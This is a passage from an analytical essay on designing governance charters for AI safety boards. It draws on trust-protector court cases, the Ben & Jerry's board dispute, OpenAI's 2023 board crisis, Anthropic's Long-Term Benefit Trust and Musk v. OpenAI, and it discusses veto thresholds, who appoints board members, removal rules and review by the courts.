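Ponder replied that he had no duty to supervise anyone, and the trial court ruled for him in 2005 without a trial. In 2009, in *McLean v. Patrick Davis, P.C.*, the Missouri Court of Appeals sent the case back. State law did not define a protector's job, so the judges turned to the deed. Huber interprets their decision to mean that the deed's wording created a duty. But the deed did not specify whom or what the protector should protect, and the trial court had to work out what the duty required.

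The trial judge decided that Ponder had no duty to monitor the trustees because the deed did not mention one. But Ponder could not ignore conduct that threatened the trust's purpose, and once he knew of it he might have had to remove the trustee. McLean's mother still lost because she had not proved that Ponder's inaction after he learned of the problem cost the trust any particular sum, and an expert said the money was gone before then. The appeal court upheld this result in *McLean v. Ponder* in October 2013.

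Bove disagrees with the ruling on monitoring. He is not neutral, since the trust had wanted him as an expert witness and the judge excluded his evidence on legal duties, but his argument is good. The holder of a fiduciary power must consider from time to time whether to use it, and a protector can hardly decide whether to dismiss a trustee without looking at what the trustee has done.

A veto would have made Ponder's inaction harder to excuse. If payments above $20,000 had needed his consent, the trustees would have had to ask him each time, and he could not have claimed ignorance. Someone who can only remove the decision-maker may not learn of a payment until the money is gone. Anthropic's trustees, whose main power is to choose directors, face a similar problem.

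A charter that relies on a power of removal should therefore require regular reviews and make managers report specified events, such as a failed safety test, within a few days. The reports would also show what the members knew and when, which would help supply the proof that McLean's mother lacked.

### A protector who rewrote the trust during a lawsuit

Zaven Minassian, a Florida man, created a trust mainly to support his wife after his death. He died in 2010, and his children sued her, alleging that she was mismanaging the trust. She argued that they had no right to sue because her trust would end when she died, and the children would then receive anything left through new trusts. The deed was unclear about this, and the trial judge let the case continue.

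The deed also let the widow appoint a protector with power to correct ambiguities and drafting errors. After losing her motion to dismiss the case, she appointed the lawyer who had drafted the deed. He amended the disputed article to support her argument.

The trial judge struck out the amendment. He thought the original deed clearly gave the children an interest in the existing trust, and that the change would leave the widow free "to do as she wishes" without accounting to them. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed his decision in *Paula Minassian v. Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian* (2014), finding the deed ambiguous. The protector had testified, without contradiction, that the husband wanted separate trusts and expected his children to bring this kind of challenge. The husband had also chosen to have a protector resolve such doubts, and the appeal judges thought that having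 a court resolve them instead would defeat his intent.

There is a reasonable case for the decision. The drafter had discussed the plan with Minassian and probably knew what he meant. The deed also allowed an amendment that disadvantaged some beneficiaries if it furthered the settlor's probable wishes, and a private correction can spare a family years of litigation.

The arrangement is open to objection because one side in the lawsuit chose the protector who rewrote the rules. He was also correcting his own drafting, so he had a professional reputation to defend. The widow's lawyer on the appeal came from The Andersen Firm, apparently the protector's own firm. The judges accepted that the protector had carried out the settlor's wishes but did not explain why someone with these ties should decide the matter.

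The amendment did not end the lawsuit. In a 2018 follow-up decision summarised by Midpage, the same appeal court held that the children were beneficiaries under Florida's trust code and could challenge the widow's management. By then they had also sued the protector, William Andersen, and his firm.

A developer could use the same tactic if its charter let the company's lawyers "clarify" defined terms. Suppose the enforcer sues because the developer gave an unapproved model to 500 business customers. The lawyers could then redefine "release" as a launch to the general public. The charter should bar anyone from changing a disputed clause until the dispute ends, and no party to the dispute should choose who interprets the clause.

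### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement preserved an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever on the social mission and brand integrity, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

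In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The board wanted to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states responded by selling pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, and Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

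The board and Unilever then fought over what Ben & Jerry's could say and who could sit on the board. Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors sued, alleging that Unilever had censored statements about the war in Gaza and forced out a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, resigned in protest that September.

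Magnum introduced a code of conduct and term limits that counted years already served. Six of the eight members of Ben & Jerry's board left, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) dates her removal to December 2025, but *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, 2026) places all six departures in 2026.

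The other founder, Ben Cohen, accused Magnum in June 2026 of destroying the brand. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). In July the brand's charitable foundation warned that it could not keep operating unless Magnum restored its funding. Magnum said it was firmly committed to providing the money (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

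*Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that on August 21, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules. They could also sue on their own behalf over payments that Unilever allegedly owed under a 2022 settlement, including $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers.

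Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that Cohen argued the company had added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

Magnum filed counterclaims on September 4, alleging that Mittal had breached fiduciary duties to both companies. It accuses her of appointing friends to the board and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Magnum still has to prove these allegations. Mittal is suing for defamation, and her lawyers say Magnum is trying to intimidate her because of her advocacy for Palestinian rights.

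The no-conflict rule would apply to grants of this kind if Mittal had a say in them. Disclosure and a decision by people with no tie to the nonprofit would have settled the question when the foundation made the grants.

Whether the Ben & Jerry's independent board overreached in 2021 depends on whether the Israeli licence was part of its mission. The 2000 agreement might have settled this by listing the decisions that needed the board's consent. It is clearer that the board was weak in practice, because the parent company found a way to keep the ice cream on sale, paid for the foundation, and could change the rules on who served. A stronger agreement would have given the directors a right to sue on the company's behalf and required their consent to any new eligibility rules.

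### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had clear legal power to dismiss its chief executive, and on November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fan and Nguyen (2025) report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the board's chair, Greg Brockman, had not been part of the meeting and quit the company the same day. Brockman said that only one member of the management team, Mira Murati, had known in advance.

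Within a day, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. The board had named Murati interim chief executive, but it replaced her on November 19. The next day, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to join them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Fried and Reiter give the figures as 700 out of 770, which is still more than 90 percent.

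Altman returned as chief executive on November 22. Of the four directors who had served with him and Brockman, only Adam D'Angelo joined the new board.

No court overturned Altman's dismissal. The board gave way because it could not run the company without its staff, who could leave for jobs elsewhere. A duty of loyalty would not have changed that. A duty of care might have helped a little by requiring the directors to prepare a successor, consult the people whose support they needed and assemble their evidence before acting. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, as Gioino reports, but in November 2023 the employees had little more than the board's short statement to judge the decision by.

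Staff have less reason to oppose a safety board when it refuses a release than when it dismisses the chief executive, because everyone keeps their job. Pressure could still grow during a long halt, particularly if employees own shares. The charter could require the developer's main supply and investment contracts to bar suppliers and investors from withdrawing computing power or money for six months because of a board decision, though this could not stop hundreds of employees from resigning.

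Fan and Nguyen propose a law that would require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would make it harder for a company to abolish its committee during a crisis, but the members could still resign under the kind of pressure OpenAI's directors faced.

### The argument that mission guardians backfire

Critics usually expect the guardians of a company's mission to do too little. Founders, investors and employees with shares press guardians to put profit first, and guardians gain nothing by resisting. Fried and Reiter accept that risk but argue that guardians may also do too much and harm both investors and the mission, which they call "double trouble". Guardians who choose their own successors and have no stake in the profits can make drastic decisions at other people's expense. Those people may then retaliate and destroy what the guardians wanted to protect.

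Fried and Reiter see a danger in both corporate cases, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop the Israeli licensee's sales, but the licensee ended up with permanent rights. OpenAI's directors, apparently acting partly for safety reasons, nearly wiped out the company's investors when they fired Sam Altman. Altman came back, most of the directors left, and several prominent researchers later started competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the danger, since the nonprofit still appoints every director of the business.

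They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They call this power a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that he expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans.

The evidence for the argument is thin. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies with such guardians, and Fried acknowledges that Anthropic's arrangement has not yet been tested under pressure. The investors' losses are also hard to attribute. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the 2021 announcement, but part of the fall came in January 2022, when investors reacted badly to its £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

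Harm to the mission is even harder to measure, because it requires guessing what would have happened if the guardians had done nothing. OpenAI's safety researchers might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter count Murati among the safety-minded researchers whose departure hurt the company, yet she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. But Murati and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors in 2023, each founded a new company without a guardian structure. That is some evidence that people close to the crisis lost faith in the idea, or at least didn't want its drawbacks.

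Both stories also support the view that the guardians had too little power to enforce their decisions, since Unilever could keep the ice cream on sale and OpenAI's employees could leave. On that view, the remedy is to make legitimate decisions harder to evade. Fried and Reiter reach nearly the opposite conclusion and would make it easier to remove the guardians.

Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) reports Fried and Reiter's own suggestion that a kill switch may make guardians less effective on safety. It also reports supporters' view that advanced AI could create risks to society that ordinary corporate governance cannot handle. In the earlier example of a thirteen-week delay, waiting saved lives on average but cost the developer far more than it gained. Investors who considered only their shares would remove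 a board that insisted on waiting.

Fried and Reiter's warning is most useful as a reason not to give a board only drastic powers. If a board's only real power is to dismiss the chief executive, it may wait too long to act and then cause a crisis. It has less reason to risk the whole company if it can refuse a single release and explain what would change its mind.

### Which failures fiduciary duties can reach

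| Failure | Examples | Can fiduciary duties reach it? | What else the charter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the wrong person | Pugachev; the Jersey and Guernsey protectors; *Minassian*, on its critics' view | Yes, if the power is fiduciary and someone can sue | Independent appointments and a named purpose |
| Doing nothing | *McLean* | Partly; the holder must consider using the power, but may have no duty to monitor | Regular reviews and automatic reports |
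| Overreaching | The Jersey protector; perhaps Ben & Jerry's board in 2021 | Partly; they forbid improper purposes but not every honest misjudgement | A precise list of powers and a duty to consider consequences |
| Being right in law but without practical power | OpenAI's board in 2023; Ben & Jerry's board from 2022 | No | Secure funding, a right to sue, and contracts that bind suppliers and investors |

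Passive board members will probably escape paying damages even when they owe a duty. Someone injured by a model would have to prove that a diligent board would have refused consent and that the refusal would have prevented the injury. McLean's mother could not prove a comparable link, even though her case involved only one trust and one set of accounts. A right to make the board consider a problem when it arises would be more useful than a claim for compensation.

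Overreach is hard to judge because a bold decision and a badly judged one can look alike at the time. If OpenAI's directors honestly believed that Altman was misleading them, dismissing him was a proper use of their power. A court could have asked whether they informed themselves adequately, but would have had little reason to replace their judgement with its own.

Fiduciary duties bind the board but not the people who can defeat it, so they cannot give the board practical power. They may also make a weak board's choice harder. If the developer's engineers threaten to join a less careful rival unless the board approves a release, a member who serves a safety mission has to take the threat seriously, because refusing could make the world less safe. But if the board gives in to every threat, anyone who wants a release will learn to threaten it. The charter could let members weigh a threat's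 likely effect on safety, and require them to record who made it and report it to the enforcer before they vote.

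## Writing the rules for appointing, removing and overriding the board

A board can also lose its veto under the terms of its own charter, even if no one threatens it. The deeds of the Bermuda family trusts in *A v C*, which the judges called the X Trusts, barred the trustees from paying out capital without the protectors' written consent, but other clauses removed that veto in three situations.

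### How the veto in the X Trusts could disappear

Briggs and Richards set out the wording, which was nearly the same in all but one of the trusts. While a trust had no protector, the trustees could read the deed as if it did not mention consent. If the protectors disagreed about a proposal, the trustees had to consult each of them and consider their views, but could then go ahead. The protectors could also waive the need for consent, before or after the trustees decided, or give up their powers permanently.

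A family might want clauses like these so that trustees can pay for an operation without waiting for two protectors to agree. But in an AI charter, the same clauses would let a developer release a model if all five board members resigned, if one consented while four refused, or if the board had signed away its powers.

The clause on disagreement weakened the protectors' veto. It required the protectors to decide unanimously but let the trustees act whenever the protectors failed to agree, so a refusal needed every protector's vote. The Bermuda courts treated this as a sign that the protectors had only a limited role. The Privy Council drew the opposite conclusion, because a settlor who wanted protectors to catch unlawful payments would be unlikely to let the trustees make a payment that any protector thought unlawful.

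A safety board's charter should forbid the board from giving up or transferring its veto. Counsel for A's branch argued that protectors might need to waive consent when a decision was urgent or repeated one they had already approved. The judges found these examples unpersuasive, and neither example explained why protectors would need a power to abandon the office permanently. A board can handle repeated decisions by consenting in advance to a defined kind of routine update for, say, six months. It should be able to withdraw that consent for updates the developer has not yet released.

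### Filling an empty office

The charter should require the board's consent even while seats are empty. That way the developer can't gain from a vacancy, though it might be unable to release anything if nobody fills the seats. Courts have sometimes solved this problem for family trusts by making the appointment themselves. The Isle of Man court in *Rawcliffe v Steele* held that it could appoint a protector for a trust that could not function without one. In *Piedmont*, the court appointed a professional company as protector after the original protector, the father of the family, resigned.

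A clause like the one in the X Trusts lets the trust function without a protector, which weakens the argument for such an appointment and gives the trustees a reason to leave the office empty. Under the X Trusts deeds, each protector could appoint a successor, but if none did, the trustees chose one, even though the protector was supposed to check them.

A dispute in the Isle of Man shows what can happen when a trustee controls the appointment of a protector. Rosalia Radici Pesenti set up four family trusts in 1994. All the adult beneficiaries of one later asked the trustee to appoint a new protector, and it declined. According to Sovereign Group's *Manx Appeal Court orders trustee to reconsider decision not to appoint protector*, the appeal court ordered the trustee in 2021 to reconsider. Appleby's *Trust protectors and the exercise of trustee powers*, apparently about the same case, says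 the last protector had resigned in 2017, when litigation over the trusts began in Italy. The trustee was opposing the main beneficiary in that litigation.

If each week of delay cost an AI developer $100 million, a four-year vacancy would cost it about $21 billion if it needed consent throughout. If the board exists only by contract, a court might not use its powers over trusts to help fill the vacancy. The charter should therefore name alternates who can sit immediately, give the usual appointer a deadline of perhaps 30 days, and name someone else to choose if that deadline passes. A court should be the last resort, and the charter should state who may apply to it.

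### How many votes a refusal should need

Suppose each of the five members has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that she votes as the developer wants whatever the evidence shows. Suppose also that one member's capture does not affect another's chance of capture. If a refusal needs all five votes, the board can issue a justified refusal only if no member is captured, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If a refusal needs three votes, the board can issue it unless at least three members are captured, and the probability is 0.99. If each member has a 30% chance of being captured, the two probabilities fall to 0.17 and 0.84.

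At the other extreme, a charter could let any one member block a release. This would protect almost every justified refusal, but also mistaken ones. If each member independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time.

| Votes needed to refuse | Justified refusal survives (10% chance of capture) | Justified refusal survives (30%) | Wrongful veto (10% chance of error) | Wrongful veto (30%) |
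|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Over 99.99% | 99.8% | 41% | 83% |
| Two | 99.95% | 97% | 8% | 47% |
| Three | 99.1% | 84% | 0.9% | 16% |
| Five | 59% | 17% | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |

Three votes is a sensible default, but a founder who fears an irreversible disaster might prefer two. Suppose one proposal in ten is dangerous and the 10% figures apply. Over 1,000 proposals, a two-vote rule would stop about 0.8 more dangerous releases than a three-vote rule, but would wrongly block about 66 more safe ones. Requiring only two votes is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous release does at least 81 times as much harm as a wrongful veto. If a wrongful veto costs $1.3 billion, as the thirteen-week delay did in the earlier example, the dangerous release would have to do about $105 billion of harm. A disaster that killed a million people would easily exceed that, but the harm from a model that made email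 fraud a little easier probably wouldn't.

### Why one appointer is dangerous

The figures in the table are too optimistic if the same person chose all five members. Suppose this person has a 10% chance of picking only loyalists and a 90% chance of picking only independent people. Each member still has a 10% chance of being captured, but either all five are captured or none is. A justified refusal survives 90% of the time, whether it needs one vote or five. Under the three-vote rule, the chance of failure rises from less than 1% to 10%.

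Dividing the appointments restores most of the protection. Suppose three appointers fill two seats, two seats and one seat, and each has a separate 10% chance of picking loyalists. If a refusal needs three votes, loyalists can block it only when at least two appointers have picked them, so the board can still refuse about 97% of the time. No appointer should fill three seats, because three loyalists are enough to block a refusal. Members with different appointers can still make the same mistake if the same managers brief them all, so they also need separate access to the evidence.

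The choice of appointers involves several trade-offs:

| Who appoints | Main advantage | Main danger | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing members | They know the job, and the developer has no say | A captured majority can choose successors like itself | Others fill most of the seats |
| The developer | It knows the technology and can act quickly | It may choose people who will consent | It suggests candidates but does not choose |
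| A court | A judge has no stake in the release | Judges act slowly and may know little about AI | It acts only when others fail to |
| The state | It can act for the public | Officials may want the model themselves, or want to punish the developer | Officials cannot dismiss a member over a vote |
| Outside institutions | They can supply experts, and their interests differ | They may depend on the developer's grants | Several institutions fill one seat each |

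Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's independent board did. This keeps management out of the choice, but the trustees may pick people who think as they do, and nobody outside can easily correct a series of bad choices. Having a university or scientific academy make the appointments would bring in outside judgment, but its leaders might know little about the candidates' views on AI and could decline to take part in a commercial company's disputes.

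When a legislature has created the board, the government has the best claim to appoint its members. But governments also buy AI models for their armies and police, and a minister may want a release that the board thinks is dangerous. A mix of appointers seems better than any single one, provided each must act by a deadline.

### Removing a member

If the developer can remove a member without giving a reason, she knows she may lose her seat for refusing approval. Allowing removal only for cause protects her better, but how much better depends on what counts as cause. Under another clause in the X Trusts, the protectors could replace the trustees in an "emergency", which could include anything likely to impede the proper administration of the trust. The protectors decided in their "sole and absolute discretion" whether an emergency existed. If a developer held the same power over its safety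 board, it could call a refusal an emergency and replace the members.

The charter should list the grounds for removing a member, such as dishonesty, an undisclosed conflict of interest, incapacity or repeated absence. It should state that a member can never be removed for a vote or for a disagreement with management. The enforcer could bring the case, and a court or arbitrator could decide it. If the allegation is serious, an alternate could sit in the member's place until the decision.

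Removal without cause is easier to justify when a member is merely ineffective. She may attend every meeting but never read a test report, and proving that in court would take months. Fixed terms also remove such members, more slowly but with less risk. The terms should not be too short, because colleagues or appointers could then remove a member without giving a reason, by not renewing her term. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who disagrees with the others could lose her seat within a year.

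Members limited to a single five-year term could not hope for reappointment. If one of the five terms ends each year, an appointer who gained control of appointments to every seat would need three years to replace a majority. The charter should also provide that a refusal stands after the members who voted for it leave. Otherwise the developer could try to change the membership and then treat the earlier vote as void.

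### The checks on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The listing added checks on the trust, which elects four of the seven directors. The most important check concerns one of those four, the "designated" director. When the trustees choose this director, or remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can decline to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the company's employees (*Anthropic上市在即*, 凤凰网, 2026, a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article).

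The trustees can therefore freely choose only three directors, and the founders can elect three others. If those two groups disagree about delaying a model, the designated director has the deciding vote. If he sides with the founders and the trustees try to remove him, the committee can send the dispute to the employees, and the company could release the model before they finish voting.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent committee for this work, but it exempts "controlled" companies. KSL reports that Anthropic counts as controlled because of the trust's power over the board. The exemption lets Amodei help challenge the trustees' choice, even though they indirectly supervise her.

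Employees probably vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic's registration statement describes as stock for employees other than the co-founders, with a vote only on "certain limited matters". Employees are in some ways a good choice to settle such a dispute, since many understand the models and some would notice if the trustees were behaving foolishly. But they also work for the managers and may own ordinary shares that would lose value in a delay. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all employees sided with the chief executive against the board. A founder who copies this check should set a deadline for the vote, require a secret ballot, and state who fills the seat until the vote ends.

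The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, so any four of them can control it. ifeng (凤凰网) reports that if they can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary stockholders' votes.

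The Class F share cannot override the trust by itself, because it has no vote on the trust's four directors. Combined with the employee vote, it comes close, because the founders elect three directors and the employees may be able to keep a fourth in office against the trustees' wishes. Mowshowitz probably means this when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

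He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. When most of them have gone and the Class F stock no longer exists, the board will split into three groups of similar size, whose members will serve three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors of a divided board only for cause. The trustees could then dismiss directors without cause only if the certificate of incorporation made an exception, so anyone copying the arrangement should check for one. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its stock. Even if someone with no duty to the mission acquired it, the directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

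### The older stockholder override

Before the listing, stockholders reportedly also had the power to end the trust by supermajority, the "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter praised. loops found no such power in the certificate in force in early October and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement.

The registration statement's cover does not mention a stockholder supermajority. Readers can check the trust agreement, which Anthropic has since filed, to see whether the override still exists, what majority it requires and which shares count.

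Whether the founders' shares count could decide who holds the override. Suppose an override needs two-thirds of all votes and the founders' 50.1% counts. Investors could not end the trust alone, because they have 49.9%. The founders could end it with another 16.6 percentage points, about a third of the remaining votes. If the founders' shares did not count, they could not protect the trust and could do little to end it. A clause that refers only to "a supermajority of stockholders" would therefore be too vague in a company with founder shares.

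### Does an override weaken the board or correct it?

Critics think these checks leave the trust weak where it matters most. The trustees are supposed to restrain the company's leaders under pressure, but those leaders can influence who holds the deciding seat on the board. This arrangement fits Mowshowitz's doubts about the trust as a safety body. The trustees may choose sensible directors in ordinary times and still lose the dispute in which a founder would most want them to prevail. They might also avoid that dispute if they expect to lose it, so the absence of an override wouldn't prove to outsiders that the threat of one had no effect.

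The designers allow for the possibility that the trustees will be wrong. Morley and colleagues called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and if an experiment in controlling a company fails, there has to be a way to end it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors with the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit at key moments. The trustees supply that accountability, but they choose their own successors and own no shares, so somebody has to be able to act if they become careless or pursue their own aims. In its 2026 filing, Anthropic similarly says it planned for the loss of the trust's stock in order to keep "long-term flexibility" if circumstances change.

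The voting figures give some support to both views. A board with five independent members and a three-vote rule would preserve 99% of its justified refusals, but only 79% would remain if stockholders wrongly overrode one in five. The override would do little good in return, since this board would wrongly block fewer than 1% of safe models. But if one person chose the whole board and it wrongly blocked 10% of safe models, an override that corrected nine in ten of those errors would reduce the figure to 1%.

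An override is more useful when a board's members are likely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's trustees choose one another, which supports the designers' argument for an override. But the founders and employees are poor judges of when the trustees have made a mistake, because many of them stand to lose money when the trustees are right. It would be better to divide the appointments among different parties, and then make the override rare and slow.

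The charter should also separate the power to dismiss the board from the power to choose its replacement. Stockholders who hold both can replace a board that blocks a release with one that will approve it. If outside institutions choose the new members, stockholders can still remove a board that has stopped doing its job, but the next board may also block the release.

A clause along these lines might read:

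> The Board has five seats. Three Outside Institutions must each fill one, and the other Members must fill the remaining two. Each Member serves a single term of five years. A release needs the consent of three Members, even while seats are vacant. An Alternate must sit in any vacant seat. If nobody fills a seat within 30 days, the Enforcer must do so, or ask the Court to. The Board must not give up or transfer its veto. Only the Court may remove a Member, and only for dishonesty, an undisclosed conflict, incapacity or repeated absence. Stockholders with three-quarters of the votes may dismiss the whole Board if the Enforcer certifies in writing that it has abandoned the Purpose. The dismissal takes effect after 180 days, and the Outside Institutions must then fill all five seats. Any earlier refusal stands until the new Board decides on a fresh request.

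Requiring the enforcer's certificate prevents investors from dismissing the board merely because it is expensive. It also makes the enforcer a target, so the developer should have no say in choosing the enforcer. The clause needs to define "votes" so that it is clear whether founder shares count.

The first board needs a separate rule, because there are no existing members to fill two of the seats. The founder will usually want to choose those two people, which is tolerable if the outside institutions fill the other three seats before the developer makes its first request. Even if both the founder's members were loyalists, the other three could still refuse a request. The founder's members should start with terms of one and two years, and the institutions' members with three, four and five, so that the founder's members leave first. The institutions' three members should choose the first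 replacement without the founder's remaining appointee.

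## Providing for review by the courts

A developer that loses $100 million a week because of a refusal will ask a court to overturn it. People put at risk by a careless consent may want a court's help too. Whether a judge can help depends on who may sue, which faults the judge may correct, when the case reaches court and what the judge can order.

Suppose a charter requires three votes out of five for a release, and the board refuses by three to two. The developer then learns that one of the three who refused owns shares in a rival. It complains about this conflict of interest, and it also argues that the board ignored a late set of test results and was wrong to refuse because the model is safe. A court would treat these three complaints very differently.

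### Who may sue

The developer can usually challenge a refusal, because it is a party to the charter and is losing money. Finding someone to challenge a bad consent is harder, because the developer wanted the release and the people it endangers may not know about it. A named enforcer can bring that challenge, provided the charter gives the enforcer a right to the board's papers and a budget for lawyers.

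Stockholders could sue instead, as under the 2023 description of Anthropic's trust. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute sets how much stock they must own to sue a public benefit corporation's directors over the balance of interests. At a private developer worth $200 billion, they would need 2% of the shares, worth $4 billion. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough, so 200 people with $10,000 each could sue together. But section 367 covers suits against directors, so it would not let stockholders challenge an outside safety board.

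An attorney general can enforce a charity's duties, a power that covers the OpenAI Foundation but not an ordinary commercial company. The office can achieve a lot without a trial. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let OpenAI restructure. But nobody can easily force an attorney general to act, and an office that negotiated an agreement can also relax it. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes to make a share sale easier.

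One of the concessions requires that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Zico Kolter sit only on the nonprofit's board. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not named one after ten months. An outsider who wanted to enforce the deadline could probably do little except write to the attorneys general. In *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, the nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui suggests that a judge who thought an attorney general was staying out for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to protect the public.

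### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued, alleging that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning into a closed-source, for-profit business. California's attorney general denied him relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf (OpenAI, *Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025). Musk therefore needed standing of his own.

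Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held in January 2026 that Musk could sue both as the settlor of the alleged trust and because of his special interest in its purpose. Her order, in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), explains that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California until 1964, when the state's supreme court also allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" to sue. In 2005 a lower court let a donor sue over claims that the University of California, Los Angeles had taken money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery without hiring anyone qualified.

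OpenAI replied that Musk had given through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money and takes the donor's advice on where to send it. OpenAI argued that Musk lost any right to sue when he gave up ownership of the money. The judge disagreed, because Musk had advised the gifts and the intermediaries had made them. She thought a different ruling would leave fewer people able to enforce many charitable trusts.

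The judge did not decide whether a trust existed. She left two questions for trial: whether Musk had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source, as he claimed, and whether he had sued in time.

*Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict. The jurors did not decide the allegations, and Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The ruling on standing is therefore one trial judge's reading of California law, and a higher court could still reject it.

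If the ruling survives, large donors to a developer's nonprofit parent may be able to enforce its mission even if no document names them. The ruling does not help members of the public who gave no money. Donors should also write down their conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing in early 2025, the judge asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract.

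The charter should set its own time limits for court challenges. A developer can challenge a refusal within two weeks, since it knows its loss at once. Harm from a bad consent may take years to appear, so challenges to consents need a longer limit. Delaware allows a written contract involving at least $100,000 to set a period of up to 20 years for claims under it.

### Faults a court can correct

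Judges reviewing a fiduciary's decision look for only five faults. Bad faith, an improper purpose and an unauthorised conflict of interest are faults of loyalty. The other two, inadequate deliberation and irrationality, can occur even when a board is honest.

The leading English case on deliberation is *Pitt v Holt*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2013. A woman managed her husband's compensation after a road accident damaged his brain. On professional advice she put the money into a trust, and nobody considered inheritance tax. The court held that if a fiduciary acts within its powers but fails to consider something relevant, a judge can undo the decision only if the failure was serious enough to breach the fiduciary's duty. She had reasonably relied on her advisers, so she had not breached her duty. The court set the trust aside on a separate ground, that she had made a serious mistake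 in giving the money away.

Under this test, whether the developer's complaint succeeds depends on why the board ignored the late results. If the results arrived before the vote and no one opened the file, the members probably breached their duty. If a competent expert wrongly told the board that the results didn't matter, the members probably didn't breach their duty, and the refusal stands.

Under *Pitt v Holt*, a claim that the board deliberated inadequately may fail if managers hid an alarming result from it, because the members who approved the release did nothing wrong. The enforcer might still prove fraud, but a charter can avoid the argument by making consent void if the developer withheld or misstated material evidence.

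Irrationality is a rarer finding, because a judge would have to conclude that no reasonable board could have made the decision. Refusing a model on an astrologer's advice would meet that test, but a board would not be irrational to refuse one because 1,000 failed attacks cannot rule out a small success rate.

| Complaint about the board | Likely answer under the wider role |
|---|---|
| A member who refused owns shares in a rival | The court can intervene, even if she voted honestly |
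| The board refused in order to make the developer cancel an unrelated contract | The court can intervene, because the purpose is improper |
| No one read test results that arrived before the vote | The court can probably intervene |
| The board followed competent but mistaken advice | The court will probably leave the decision alone |
| The board was too cautious | The court will leave the decision alone unless it was irrational |

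The last row covers the developer's claim that the model is safe. If the charter gives the board the wider role, the developer has agreed that the board, not a judge, will decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### Asking a court in advance

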